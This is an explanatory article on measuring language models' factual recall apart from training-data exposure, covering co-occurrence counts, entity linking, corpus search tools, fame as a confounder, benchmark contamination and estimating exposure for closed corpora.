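# Measuring Factual Recall in Language Models Without Confounding by Training Data Exposure

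## What factual recall means and how exposure confounds its measurement

In research on language models, factual recall is a model's ability to state a fact correctly from what it learned in training, without the help of a document or search engine. Researchers usually measure it by asking many questions and counting the correct answers. A high score is hard to interpret because it can result either from a model that learns and retrieves facts well or from training text that repeated those particular facts thousands of times.

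A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In *Language Model Behavior*, Chang and Bergen (2023) give the example of "This is preposterous!", which splits into six tokens. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes the probability of each possible next token. This computation depends on the model's parameters, which are adjustable numbers. Models usually had between 100 million and 500 billion parameters at the time of Chang and Bergen's survey.

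Pretraining sets a model's parameters by having it predict each token in a huge body of text, its training corpus. After each batch, an algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly to make the correct tokens more probable. Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026) count 7.4 trillion tokens in the corpus behind OLMo 3, a family of open models, in *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*. No step stores facts individually. When the corpus contains the sentence "Dante was born in Florence", the update makes "Florence" a little more probable after words like those, and the model learns Dante's birthplace gradually from many such updates.

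Developers save copies of a model's parameters during training, called checkpoints, and researchers can question successive checkpoints to see which facts the model learns and forgets. Repetition helps a model recall facts but doesn't fully determine which ones it recalls. *LMEnt* (2025) compared checkpoints 20,000 training steps apart. The model learned 8% of the facts that appeared in ten or fewer passages between checkpoints, and forgot 5.2% of those that appeared in more than a thousand.

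For measurement, a fact has three parts: a subject, a relation and an answer. In *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019) wrote one as (Dante, born-in, Florence) and counted a model as knowing it if the model could complete "Dante was born in". They wrote one sentence by hand for each relation. Because another wording sometimes drew a better answer, they called their results a lower bound on what the models know. A closed-book question is one that the model must answer from its parameters alone, a term that goes back to *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters* (2020). Recall means answering a closed-book question correctly. Encoding means that the parameters hold the fact, whether or not ordinary questions bring it out. Exposure is how often, and in what forms, the training corpus stated the fact.

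### Four routes to "Florence"

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023) use "In what city was the poet Dante born?" as their running example in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*. A model might answer "Florence".

The obvious explanation for a model recalling a fact is that its training corpus stated the fact many times. For each question in a trivia benchmark, Kandpal and colleagues counted the training documents that mention both the subject and the answer. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered 25% of questions correctly when there were about ten such documents and more than 55% when there were about ten thousand.

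A model can also guess from the name. Dante Alighieri sounds Italian, and Kandpal and colleagues' list of valid answers to the question includes "Italy", so a model could score here without knowing anything about him. *E-BERT* (Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze, 2019) reports that BERT, an early Google model that fills in blanks, answered as someone guessing from names would, making the actor Jean Marais a native speaker of French, which is right, and Daniel Ceccaldi, also a French actor, a native speaker of Italian. When Poerner and colleagues deleted the questions with helpful names from Petroni and colleagues' test, BERT's score fell from 29.2% to 20.2%. Most of the fall came from questions whose answer appears in the subject's name, such as who makes the Apple Watch. A variant of BERT that received a code for each person or thing in place of the spelled-out name scored 29.1% before the deletion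 and 28.2% after, which suggests that the deleted questions weren't just the easy ones.

Some research has counted guesses of this sort as knowledge. In *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024) re-examined 1,209 facts that earlier work had treated as known to GPT-2 XL, and judged that 510 of the answers probably rested on surface cues.

Models guess better when fewer answers are plausible, so guessing works well for questions about countries and native languages and badly for open-ended trivia. In *NanoKnow*, Gu, Jedidi and Lin (2026) searched the training corpus of nanochat, a family of small open models, for the answers to two sets of general questions. A model with 1.9 billion parameters correctly answered 0.8% of the questions without supporting text in one set and 1.5% in the other. For questions with supporting text, it answered 19.6% and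 11.4% correctly. Some of the unsupported questions are odd (one asks who won "last year's" basketball title), so the questions themselves probably explain part of the gap.

A model could also infer a fact that the corpus never states. If one document says that Dante died in exile from his native city and another says that Florence banished him, a model could conclude that he was born in Florence. Models do this poorly in a single step. *ImplicitHop* (2026) tested DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron, with their step-by-step reasoning switched off, on questions that chain two facts. The models knew each fact separately but chained them correctly only 37–64% of the time. Inference also depends on exposure. In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) controlled which people appeared in pretraining passages that combine facts. The models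 learned to answer new combined questions about those people but never about anyone else, even when they got 97% of the single facts right.

The last possibility is contamination, meaning that the benchmark's own question and answer are in the training corpus. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) gave four pretrained models a few solved test questions and a new one, and let them keep writing past the answer. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out further test questions that were not in its prompt, reproducing 85.4% of OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, with answers. Marking every leaked item wrong cut its average over 20 benchmarks from about 85 to 69 and moved it from first of the four to last. That penalty is harsh, since the model would presumably have got some of those items right without the leak. TriviaQA, the closest of the 20 to the Dante question, leaked 0.3% or less in every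 model. The test detects only exact reproduction, so a low figure is weaker evidence than a high one.

A leaked test item is, in a sense, just more exposure to the fact, but in the exact words of the test. A model that has memorised the item may therefore fail when the question is worded differently.

### Fame as a confounder

Suppose a researcher sorts facts by exposure, plots the share that the model recalls at each level, and gets a rising line. This plot is the recall curve. The rise can't be read simply as the effect of exposure, because fame affects the score in more than one way. One way is through exposure. People write about Dante because he is famous, their writing raises the exposure of facts about him, and exposure leads the model to encode those facts, which makes recall possible.

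One confound is the wording of the questions. To check whether rare facts attract harder questions, Kandpal and colleagues had human raters answer the questions with the relevant Wikipedia text in front of them. The raters did best on questions about rare facts, perhaps because those tend to be plain factoids drawn from short articles. If these questions are also easier for models, they partly hide the effect of exposure, and accuracy rises more steeply with exposure than the plotted curve shows.

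Fame also changes how guessable an answer is. A model that knows only that a question concerns an Italian city is more likely to be right if it names a famous one. Abdallah, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options*, varied the fame of the wrong options in multiple-choice questions while keeping the question and the right answer fixed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 67.3% when the right answer was the most famous option and 58.7% when all three wrong options were more famous. Four smaller open models showed no such drop. When the wrong options were more famous, five open models picked the right option only 52% of the time on questions they had answered correctly without options. Some of that loss may come from the multiple-choice format itself, since the smaller models' overall scores changed little with the fame of the options.

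The corpus also contains many related facts about a famous subject. It covers Dante's exile, patrons and quarrels, and each of these gives a model evidence about his birthplace. An obscure poet with the same number of sentences about his birthplace would have far fewer related facts.

Fame and exposure are different, so researchers may be able to separate them. Mozafari and colleagues compared Wikipedia page views with mentions in OLMo's corpus for 2,000 people, places, organisations, artworks and products. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two orderings agree perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.76 overall but only 0.10 among the least-mentioned entities. The overall figure somewhat overstates the relationship because the sample includes only the most-mentioned and least-mentioned entities.

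Statisticians call a variable like fame a confounder because it affects both the supposed cause and the outcome, which distorts the relation between them. In the textbook example, ice cream sales and burglaries rise in the same months because warm weather increases both, so banning ice cream would not reduce burglary.

The distortion can be large. Suppose, for illustration, that for famous subjects a model recalls 80% of often-stated facts and 60% of rarely stated ones, and that for obscure subjects it recalls 50% and 30%. Frequent statement then raises recall by 20 points in either group. But if 90% of the often-stated facts and only 10% of the rarely stated ones concern famous subjects, the model recalls 77% of often-stated facts and 33% of rarely stated ones overall. The apparent effect is 44 points, more than double the real one.

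The remedy in this example is to compare like with like: work out the effect among famous subjects, then among obscure ones, and average the two. In the notation of causal inference,

P(recall | do(exposure = x)) = Σ P(recall | exposure = x, fame = z) × P(fame = z),

where the sum runs over the levels of fame z, and "do" means that someone sets the exposure to x, as opposed to merely finding it there. If half of all the facts concern famous subjects, the formula gives 65% for frequent statement and 45% for rare, and the 20 points come back.

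Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions*, applied this kind of adjustment to 32 models without retraining any of them. They found that models lean towards the answer that appears most often alongside the subject, regardless of what the question asks about it. The adjustment relies on a causal diagram that they drew themselves and revised until they agreed on it. Any confounder missing from the diagram would bias the estimates, and the data might not reveal the omission.

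Randomisation helps control for confounders that nobody thought of. If a researcher randomly chooses which facts the corpus repeats and which it mentions once, famous and obscure subjects are split roughly evenly between the two groups, as are easy and hard questions. The split can still be uneven with ten facts, but it rarely is with thousands. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) used this method in *Hubble* when pretraining models with up to 8 billion parameters, assigning texts at random to appear between 0 and 256 times. They point out that in an ordinary model it is hard to tell whether a sentence was memorised because it was simple or because it was repeated. Random assignment addresses this by making the number of repetitions independent of how simple the sentence is.

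The texts assigned zero copies serve as a control group within the same model. Wei and colleagues also trained control models identically but without any of the inserted text, which shows how often a model gets an item right by guessing, by inference or from some other document. If a control model correctly answers 30% of the inserted questions, the insertions account for only 20 points of a 50% score in the experimental model.

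### Three quantities in one score

Users, developers and researchers want a closed-book test to measure different things. Deployed knowledge is the share of users' questions that a finished model answers correctly. Learning efficiency is how much recall a training method produces from a given amount of exposure. Retrieval is how reliably a model recalls a fact it has already encoded.

A single accuracy figure blends them. For facts with exposure x, the share of right answers is roughly

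e(x) × r(x) + g(x),

where e(x) is the share of the facts that the model has encoded, r(x) is the share of those that it manages to retrieve, and g(x) is the share it gets right by guessing or inference. The benchmark score is the average of this over whatever mix of exposures its questions happen to have. Change the mix and the score changes, with the model exactly as it was.

Someone choosing a model to use wants to measure deployed knowledge, and so should not adjust scores for exposure. If a model knows Italian literature because its corpus was full of it, that knowledge is just as useful as if the model had learned it from a single page. The user should instead check whether the benchmark's mix of questions resembles their own, since a test mostly about writers as famous as Dante will overstate how well a model answers questions about minor poets. Contamination should still be removed,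 because leaked answers raise the benchmark score but mostly don't help the model elsewhere.

To measure the learning efficiency of a new training method, a developer has to compare models with equal exposure to the facts. Christoph, Ploner and colleagues (2025) did this in *From Data to Knowledge* by training eight models on the same Wikipedia text. Within each design, the larger model did better on the rarer facts, but size made no consistent difference on the most frequent ones. Released models are much harder to compare. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026), which tested how well 16 models recall scholarly references, acknowledges that model size and training data quality change together from one generation to the next, which makes their separate effects hard to isolate.

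There is also an exception for developers whose new method is a better way of selecting text. The method may work by raising the exposure of useful facts, in which case holding exposure fixed would remove the benefit from the comparison and make a good method look useless.

A researcher studying hallucination, the confident statement of falsehoods, mostly needs to separate encoding from retrieval. If a fact is missing, the model needs more data or a larger size, but if the fact is encoded and not retrieved, the researcher needs to work on how the model uses what it has. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, estimated that leading models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encode 95–98% of the Wikipedia facts in their test, yet fail to recall 25–33% when they answer without first reasoning step by step. The researcher also needs to know whether the training corpus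 contained the fact. Elazar and colleagues argue that associating Enrico Fermi's name with Italy and answering "Rome" is a reasonable educated guess if the model's corpus never mentioned his birthplace, but a failure to learn if it did.

Restricting a study of exposure to facts that the model has encoded discards part of the effect under study, because exposure acts partly through encoding. The size of that part seems to vary with the model. In the leading models that Calderon and colleagues tested, popular and obscure facts differed by only a few points in encoding but often by more than 25 in recall, which means that rarity still hampers retrieval after a fact is encoded.

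## Counting a fact's appearances in an open training corpus

Adjusting for exposure requires measuring it. Where developers have published a model's training corpus, researchers can search it for a fact, but a search for any one wording misses the others. One page might contain "Dante was born in Florence", another "the exiled poet never again saw the city of his birth", and an Italian page "nacque a Firenze". Most researchers therefore estimate exposure with a simpler measure, the relevant document count, which is the number of documents that mention both the subject and the answer, regardless of what the documents state about them.

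### Linking names to entities

Kandpal and colleagues built the counts behind their BLOOM result in five steps.

1. They ran an entity linker over 2.1 terabytes of text, including the corpora of the open models they tested. An entity linker is a program that finds names in text and matches each one to an entry in a catalogue such as Wikidata, so that "Dante" and "Dante Alighieri" get the same identifier. The job took about three weeks on a machine with 128 processor cores.
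2. For each entity, they stored a list of the documents that mention it.
3. They ran the linker on each test question together with its accepted answers, because the extra words made the linking more accurate. The commonest entity among the accepted answers became the answer entity. For the Dante question, that is Florence.
4. From the entities in the question, they chose the one that shares the most documents with the answer entity.
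5. They counted the documents that appear on both entities' lists. They dropped a question if the linker found no entity on one side, or if the count was zero, which they put down to linking errors.

An error in the fourth step can inflate counts. One of their test questions asks which New York building the architect William Van Alen designed, and the answer is the Chrysler Building. Far more pages mention the building with its city than with its architect, so if the linker tags both the architect and New York, the rule will almost certainly choose New York, and the count will measure how famous the building is.

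To check the counts, Kandpal and colleagues took 300 questions from TriviaQA and read one randomly chosen counted document for each. In 33% of cases, the document had enough information to answer the question. Another 27% had something relevant, such as a page that names a building's architect but omits the other detail in the question. The remaining 40% contained no useful information.

Even with counts this rough, BLOOM's accuracy rose steeply, from 25% on questions with ten relevant documents to over 55% on those with ten thousand. The researchers gave each model four solved examples before each question and required an exact match with an accepted answer. They then grouped the questions into tenfold ranges of document count and averaged accuracy within each range. Accuracy also rose with model size. On questions with more than 100,000 relevant documents, the 176-billion-parameter BLOOM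 was over four times as accurate as the 560-million-parameter version. The same pattern appeared in the GPT-Neo models and on Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries.

These models date from 2022 or earlier, so the percentages are out of date. The paper's best-known extrapolation, that a BLOOM model would need over 10^18 parameters to match people on questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents, is also out of date. It extends a straight line almost seven orders of magnitude beyond the largest model tested, within one family trained on one corpus. Later work has still found that accuracy rises with the number of relevant documents, and Kandpal and colleagues' retraining test, which a later section describes, supports a causal interpretation.

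Counting documents that name both the subject and the answer is more informative than counting documents that name either one. The counts for the subject alone and the answer alone also predicted accuracy at first, but neither correlated with it among questions where the two names shared fewer than five documents. This suggests that the single counts predicted accuracy only because common names tend to appear together. *LMEnt* similarly found that the accuracy of a one-billion-parameter model tracked the number of passages naming both subject and answer more closely than the number naming either one, or Wikipedia page views.

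### What a count of 100 means

If the hand check's rates hold for a question with a relevant document count of 100, about 33 of those documents state the fact, 27 contain something related and 40 are irrelevant. The sample had 300 documents, so the 33 has a margin of error of about five either way. That margin applies to the average across questions. For any single question, the share of documents that state the fact could be anywhere from none to all, and the check can't measure that share because it draws only one document per question.

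One reason for the variation is that each count is for a pair of names, regardless of the relation between them. "In what city was Dante born?" and "Which city banished Dante?" both have the answer Florence, so they get the same count even if the corpus states one fact fifty times and the other twice.

The count also misses documents. Let C be the count, p the share of counted documents that state the fact, and s the share of all the documents stating the fact that the count catches. Then

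documents stating the fact = C × p / s.

Suppose a count finds 100 documents and a third of them state the fact (C = 100, p = 1/3). The corpus then contains about 33 documents that state it if the count catches them all (s = 1), 67 if it catches half, and 133 if it catches a quarter. Kandpal and colleagues measured p but not s, so a count of 100 may be too high or too low. To estimate s, a researcher has to find statements of the fact another way, for example by reading every document that mentions an obscure subject and checking whether the count included the ones that state the fact.

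Low counts are the most misleading. If each counted document has a one-in-three chance of stating the fact, independently of the others, then the chance that none of them does is (2/3)^C for a count of C. That is 67% for a count of 1, 13% for 5 and under 2% for 10. For many facts in the lowest band, the corpus may therefore contain no statement that the linker could find, and a model that fails on them hasn't necessarily failed to learn anything. A later section covers how this noise affects a fitted recall curve.

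### Searching for strings

Running entity linking on a large corpus takes a lot of compute, so most researchers instead search for the names as strings, using one of a few public tools.

WIMBD is the usual tool for counting pairs. *What's In My Big Data?* (Elazar, Bhagia et al., 2023) applied it to ten corpora totalling more than 35 terabytes. WIMBD's search component is an inverted index, which lists the documents containing each word, like the index of a book. A query for "Dante Alighieri" and "Florence" compares these lists and returns the number of documents that contain both.

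*Infini-gram* (Liu, Min et al., 2024) is the better tool for counting an exact phrase. Its engine searches 5 trillion tokens of open text, using an index that lists every position in the corpus, sorted by the text that starts there. All the occurrences of "born in Florence" are therefore adjacent in the list, so the engine only has to find the first and last to calculate the count. On a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens, this takes under 20 milliseconds on average, however common the phrase. The engine counts occurrences, not documents, so a biography that uses the phrase twice adds two to the count.

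The index takes up much more disk space than the text. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Infini-gram mini*, compressed it to 44% of the size of the text and covered 46 terabytes, including three web crawls from early 2025. The compressed index is slower to search. Their engine counts a short phrase within 0.4 seconds but can take 4.5 seconds to fetch a passage of 3,000 bytes. Fetching the text around 10,000 mentions of Dante, one after another, to look for Florence could take twelve hours, so the engine works well for counting phrases but not for counting how often two terms appear together. For exact phrases, *Cascade* (2026) reports a median throughput about 33 times infini-gram's on a sample of Dolma, the corpus behind several OLMo models.

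Faster search doesn't resolve ambiguous names, because many things can share a name and one thing can have many names. *LMEnt* measured this problem on English Wikipedia with 1,000 entities, using a second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to judge whether each retrieved passage really mentioned the entity. A case-sensitive search for the entity's main name was right 84% of the time in the longest result lists, compared with 27% for a search that ignored capitalization and added every known alias. Adding aliases is the obvious way to find missed mentions, but here it did more harm than good. For example, the aliases for Buffalo, New York, include "City of Light", which will also match many pages about Paris.

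*LMEnt* labels the corpus in advance, using three sources. The first is Wikipedia's hyperlinks, which human editors added. The second is an entity linker, which labels other explicit names and distinguishes, for example, Buffalo the city from Buffalo the football team. The third is coreference resolution, which works out that "the team" or "they" refers to something named earlier in the document. Together they produce about 400 million labelled mentions in 3.6 billion tokens. Retrieval by label stayed above 97% precision at every depth, and it found more correct passages than the string searches for 66–80% of the entities. When the researchers checked 112 labels by hand, they found three errors.

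The 97% is the share of passages that mention the right entity, whereas Kandpal and colleagues' 33% is the share of documents that state the fact, so the two are not comparable. Even a perfectly labelled corpus would contain pages that mention Dante and Florence without discussing his birth.

Labelled mentions also may not all deserve equal weight. Among facts that appeared in more than a thousand passages, those that *LMEnt*'s model answered correctly had a higher share of passages naming both subject and answer explicitly. If a model learns less from "he was born there" than from "Dante was born in Florence", a count that includes every pronoun will overstate the useful exposure. This evidence is correlational, and passages that use full names may differ from the rest in other ways.

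Compute is the main obstacle to labelling modern corpora. In *LMEnt*, entity linking and coreference resolution took five days on eight high-end graphics processors. At that rate, labelling the 7.4 trillion tokens behind OLMo 3 would take the same processors about 28 years. Most of the web also lacks Wikipedia's hyperlinks, which were the most valuable of the three sources of labels, though the entity linker alone did nearly as well.

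### Checking the passages with a model

Counting names can't show whether a passage states the fact, but a language model can read the passage and judge. Gu and colleagues used a model to decide which of their NanoKnow questions the nanochat corpus supports. The corpus has about 97 million documents, too many for a model to read, so the method first narrows them down.

For each question, a keyword search returns the 100 best-matching documents. A program then checks whether each one contains an accepted answer as a string, ignoring capitalization. Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, is given the 256 words on either side of the match and classifies whether the passage answers the question. Of the 3,610 Natural Questions items, 73.9% had the answer string in at least one retrieved document, and 66.2% had at least one match that also passed the model's check. For SQuAD, whose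 questions come from Wikipedia passages, the figures were 78.9% and 70.9%.

Verification removes real mistakes. For a question asking whom Justin Bieber's "Love Yourself" is about, with "Rihanna" as the accepted answer, the search had found a page on Icelandic musicians who had worked with her. Verification rejected only about one in ten matched questions, which seems low compared with the errors found in the hand check of the linked corpus. The rates differ because verification counts questions rather than documents. A question passes if any one of its documents passes, so a question with one good match and forty bad ones counts as supported.

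Gu and colleagues tested the "unsupported" label by measuring how often a small model answered the unsupported Natural Questions items correctly. It scored 0.8%, as the first section reported, or about ten right answers out of 1,220. This is reassuring, but the test is weak because the same model answers only a fifth of the supported questions correctly. If it recalls, say, 10% of the facts that its corpus states once or twice, then 8% of the unsupported questions could have answers in the corpus without pushing the score above 0.8%. The test rules out a large number of frequently stated facts among the unsupported questions, but not a small number of rare ones.

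The search's cap of 100 documents also hides differences among the most common facts. Gu and colleagues grouped questions by the number of verified documents: 1–5, 6–20, 21–50, and 51 or more. The top group therefore includes both facts with 60 supporting documents and facts with 60,000. Accuracy more than doubled from the lowest group to the highest in the two larger model sizes, but these groups can't show what happens beyond 100 documents, where Kandpal and colleagues found much of the rise. The smallest models, with 561 million parameters, showed no clear trend, which is unsurprising because they got fewer than 1% of questions exactly right.

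### From the corpus to the training run

These methods all count text in a published corpus. The model trained on something slightly different, because developers cut documents up, repeat some and sometimes train on the whole corpus more than once.

Models train on sequences of a fixed length, so long documents are split. If a history of Italy mentions Dante in chapter two and Florence in chapter nine, a whole-document count includes the pair, although the model never processed the two names together. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (Merullo, Smith and colleagues, 2025) removed this error for OLMo by reconstructing its training batches and counting a pair only when both names fell in the same sequence. The search covered about 2 trillion tokens and some 10,000 names, and took around a day on 900 processors. The resulting counts were close to WIMBD's,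 with a fitted slope of 0.94, so whole-document counting overestimates only a little on average.

The reconstruction also shows how often a pair had appeared by any given checkpoint. Counts over the full corpus include text that an early checkpoint hasn't yet been trained on, so they can overstate its exposure to the pair. The method requires the developer to publish the order of the training data as well as the text. Merullo and colleagues lacked the exact batches for GPT-J, an older open model, so they used WIMBD instead.

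Duplicates are common. Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues found that about half of the documents in RedPajama, an open corpus modelled on the training data for Meta's first Llama models, are copies of another document. In the Pile, which GPT-J trained on, the share is over 60%, because its makers deliberately repeated some sources. The researchers matched only identical texts, so these figures miss a news story republished with a new headline. A count of exposures should include copies if the developer trained on them, but including them overstates exposure if the developer removed them first. Copies also repeat the same wording of a fact, so it makes sense to report the number of distinct documents beside the total.

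Training for several epochs, or passes through the same corpus, multiplies a model's exposures to each fact but doesn't change the fact's count in the corpus. *LMEnt* trained its models for one, two, four or six epochs on the same 3.6 billion tokens, so a fact in ten passages gives a one-epoch model ten exposures and a six-epoch model sixty.

### Facts in many languages

The largest gap in most counts is that they miss a fact's appearances in languages other than English. Kandpal and colleagues counted only the English part of BLOOM's corpus, although BLOOM was trained on many languages. In *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested OLMo on 1,197 facts, each in 12 languages, at checkpoints throughout its training. For each language, they used WIMBD to count the documents in Dolma that contain both the subject and the answer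 as written in that language.

At a late checkpoint, after about 1.7 trillion tokens, the logarithm of a fact's count had a correlation of 0.93 with the probability of recalling it, with all languages pooled. The relation was also visible within single languages. In Russian, the model recalled nearly every fact with a count above a thousand.

The 0.93 correlation is between counts and a probability of recall, so it describes groups of facts and hides the variation among individual ones. It also pools languages, and English has both the highest counts and the best recall, so some of the correlation may reflect how well the model handles each language. Liu, Wang and colleagues also tried to predict recall of single facts, using the count that best separated recalled facts from the rest in each language. In Arabic and English, this rule barely beat always guessing the more common outcome. It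 classified 988 of 1,197 Arabic facts correctly, but the model recalled only 210 of them, so always predicting failure would have been right 987 times. In English, after they excluded facts that another language writes identically, the rule got 751 of 914 right, and always predicting success would have got 747.

Nearly all the facts that the model recalled correctly in Arabic had low Arabic counts. Liu, Wang and colleagues think the model learned these facts in English and carried them over. They found some evidence for this in the model's internal representations, where the Arabic versions of these questions were closer to their English counterparts than were the Arabic versions of questions about rare facts it got wrong. But the successes clustered in relations with few possible answers, such as a country's continent or a person's religion, where a model can also do well by guessing. The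 data don't settle how much of the success came from transfer and how much from guessing.

Languages that share an alphabet cause the opposite error. "France" and "Paris" are spelled the same in French and English, so a string search for the French fact also counts every English document that contains both words. Removing facts with shared spellings left the results almost unchanged in this study, but the overcounting would matter more when measuring how much a model had learned from French text alone.

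### Recognising a bad count

Chance co-occurrence is the easiest error to estimate roughly. Suppose that in a corpus of 97 million documents, 50,000 mention Dante and 100,000 mention Florence. If the two were unrelated, about 50,000 × 100,000 / 97,000,000, or 52, documents would contain both. A count of 60 would be weak evidence that the corpus links them at all. This estimate is a minimum, because names from the same subject area appear together more often than chance predicts. A better check is to count how often the subject appears with several wrong answers of the same type. If Dante appears with Ravenna nearly as often as with Florence, the Florence count is weak evidence of where he was born.

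As the first section noted, models tend to give answers that often appear near the subject, so a page that mentions Dante and Florence together may raise the chance of a correct answer even if it doesn't state the fact. A count of such pairs may therefore predict the model's answers better than it measures how often the corpus states the fact.

Other errors tend to show up as oddities in the results.

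| Error | Effect on the count | Symptom | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed paraphrases, aliases and pronouns | Too low | The model recalls unguessable facts with counts near zero | Look for other wordings of a sample of these facts |
| Ambiguous names | Too high | The count jumps when the search ignores capitals or adds nicknames | Read a random sample of matches |
| Chance co-occurrence | Too high, mostly for common names | Wrong answers have counts as high as the right one | Count the subject with wrong answers of the same type |
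| Limit on retrieved documents | Too low for common facts | Counts bunch up just below the limit | Raise the limit for a sample of questions |
| Discarded zero counts | Unseen facts vanish from the data | The recall curve has no point at zero, so nothing shows how often the model guesses right | Keep the zeros and inspect some by hand |
| Duplicate documents | High count, few wordings | Many matches have the same text around them | Report total and distinct documents |
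| Repeated epochs | Too low by a constant factor | Models with the same corpus but different numbers of epochs have curves shifted sideways | Multiply the count by the number of epochs |
| Other languages | Too low | The model recalls facts that are rare in the test language but common in English | Add counts from the corpus's main languages |

Several of these symptoms can have other causes. A model that recalls facts with zero counts may be guessing or inferring, and a curve may flatten because the model has learned all it can. Telling these cases apart requires reading documents. The most useful sample takes the same number of questions from each band of the count, because the share of documents that state the fact may well differ between famous and obscure subjects, and a single average would hide that difference. Fifty documents per band give a margin of error of about ±13 percentage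 points when a third of them state the fact. That is enough to detect a drop in the share from 60% to 20%, but not from 35% to 30%.

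## Estimating exposure when the training data are secret

The developers of most leading models do not release their training corpora. The European Union requires them to publish a summary of their training content, but the summaries are too coarse for counting facts. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) calls the template a "common minimal baseline". According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the template asks for the top 10% of the web domains that a developer scraped. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 names Common Crawl, an archive of web pages, and datasets from GitHub and Hugging Face as its public sources. Researchers cannot tell from this which pages about Dante survived the filtering. They therefore have to estimate exposure from the subject's fame, from counts in an open corpus, or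 from the model itself.

### Fame as a stand-in

The usual measure of a subject's fame is its Wikipedia page views. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) introduced PopQA, a set of 14,000 questions still used to test recall of obscure facts. The team drew facts at random from Wikidata in 16 relations, such as occupation and director, turned each into a question with a hand-written template, and recorded the monthly page views of each subject's article. They chose page views over corpus counts because matching names to subjects across billions of tokens takes a lot of compute, simpler counts are noisy, and OpenAI had not released GPT-3's corpus.

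Correct answers correlated with the logarithm of page views, at roughly 0.4 for the strongest GPT-3 model and 0.1 for a GPT-Neo model with 1.3 billion parameters. Questions that ask for a country showed no trend, because the models did well on them however famous the subject was, probably by guessing from names.

*Head-to-Tail* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2023) contains 18,171 questions about entities grouped by popularity. Sun and colleagues measured popularity by views or votes where they had them, and otherwise by density, such as the number of recorded facts about an entity. They ranked the entities of each type and split the list into head, middle and tail where the running total of popularity reached one third and two thirds. For films, the head has 767 titles and the tail has 7.5 million. GPT-4 answered 40% of head questions correctly, 33% of middle questions and 19% of tail questions.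 The groups aren't comparable across types, because the middle one holds 0.05% of films, ranked by votes, but about 15% of computer scientists, ranked by density.

Mozafari and colleagues made the most direct check on page views by comparing them with name counts in OLMo 3's corpus. The overall rank correlation was 0.76, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because they kept only the 200 rarest and 200 most common of the 5,000 entities sampled for each type. If page views separated these two groups perfectly but ordered the entities within each group at random, the correlation would still be 0.75, because three quarters of the variance in ranks lies between the two halves of a list. Among the most common entities alone, the correlation was 0.41, ranging from 0.16 for artworks to 0.70 for places. Among the rarest, it was 0.10. The rarest entities probably differ little in their counts,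 which lowers any correlation, but long-tail benchmarks need page views to work in this range.

Other comparisons give conflicting results. *The Rise of Parameter Specialization for Knowledge Storage in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a rank correlation of 0.81 between the popularity of 525 concepts and their counts in the Pile. *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026) reports a correlation of only 0.35 between page views and mentions in 200,000 Wikipedia articles, though that sample is so small that ESPN appears in it once. In the same study, density, the number of links pointing to an entity in a graph of facts, had a lower correlation with mentions, 0.31, and a correlation of 0.24 with page views. EntityQuestions, another long-tail benchmark, relies on Wikipedia hyperlinks, which none of these comparisons tested.

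Page views also describe a subject rather than a particular fact about it, so every question about Dante gets the same value, whether it concerns his birthplace or his godfather. Topic frequency, which a later section discusses as a predictor of recall, is even coarser.

The more basic problem is that fame is the confounder, so plotting recall against page views mixes the effect of exposure with fame's other effects on recall. Researchers who use page views to measure exposure cannot then adjust for fame, because page views do not vary among equally famous subjects. PopQA and Head-to-Tail are good evidence that models do worse on obscure subjects, but not of how much of that gap comes from exposure.

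### Counts borrowed from an open corpus

Counts from another corpus at least measure how often a fact's subject and answer appear together. Kandpal and colleagues compared the relevant document counts of TriviaQA questions in ROOTS (the corpus behind BLOOM), the Pile, C4, OpenWebText and Wikipedia. The rank correlations ranged from 0.87, for Wikipedia against ROOTS or the Pile, to 0.97, for ROOTS against the Pile or C4. Largely the same facts are common in all of these corpora, even though different teams collected them in different ways. To estimate counts for GPT-3, Kandpal and colleagues scaled up the OpenWebText counts to the size of its training data, and they put the results in an appendix because of the uncertainty.

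Even at a correlation of 0.95, estimates for single facts can have sizeable errors. TriviaQA's counts mostly lie between 100 and 100,000. If their logarithms follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one factor of ten, predicting a question's count in one corpus from its count in another has a typical error of a factor of two at a correlation of 0.95, and a factor of three at 0.87. The true errors may be larger, because the same entity linker processed all five corpora. It probably misread the same names in each, which makes the counts agree more than the texts do.

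Agreement is also weaker for other kinds of count. In *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded*, Nik Khah (2026) found that counts of exact copies of sentences from novels had a correlation of only 0.15 between the corpora of OLMo 2 and Pythia. A pair count should be steadier because it adds up many wordings. In *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch on different open corpora. Nearly every benchmark word occurred in all the corpora, but in different proportions, and the best corpus depended on the benchmark. Models trained on FineWeb-Edu, a selection of educational web pages, scored highest on science questions but lower than models trained on the older C4 on four commonsense tests.

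Kandpal and colleagues' five corpora date from 2022 or earlier, and developers have since changed what they train on. They now exclude some pages that an open corpus may include. In its summary for GPT-5.5, OpenAI says it applies website owners' opt-outs and uses a US government list of piracy sites to decide what to exclude. Developers also license private collections. A model trained on a local newspaper's archive, for example, could have high exposure to people whom the open web barely mentions.

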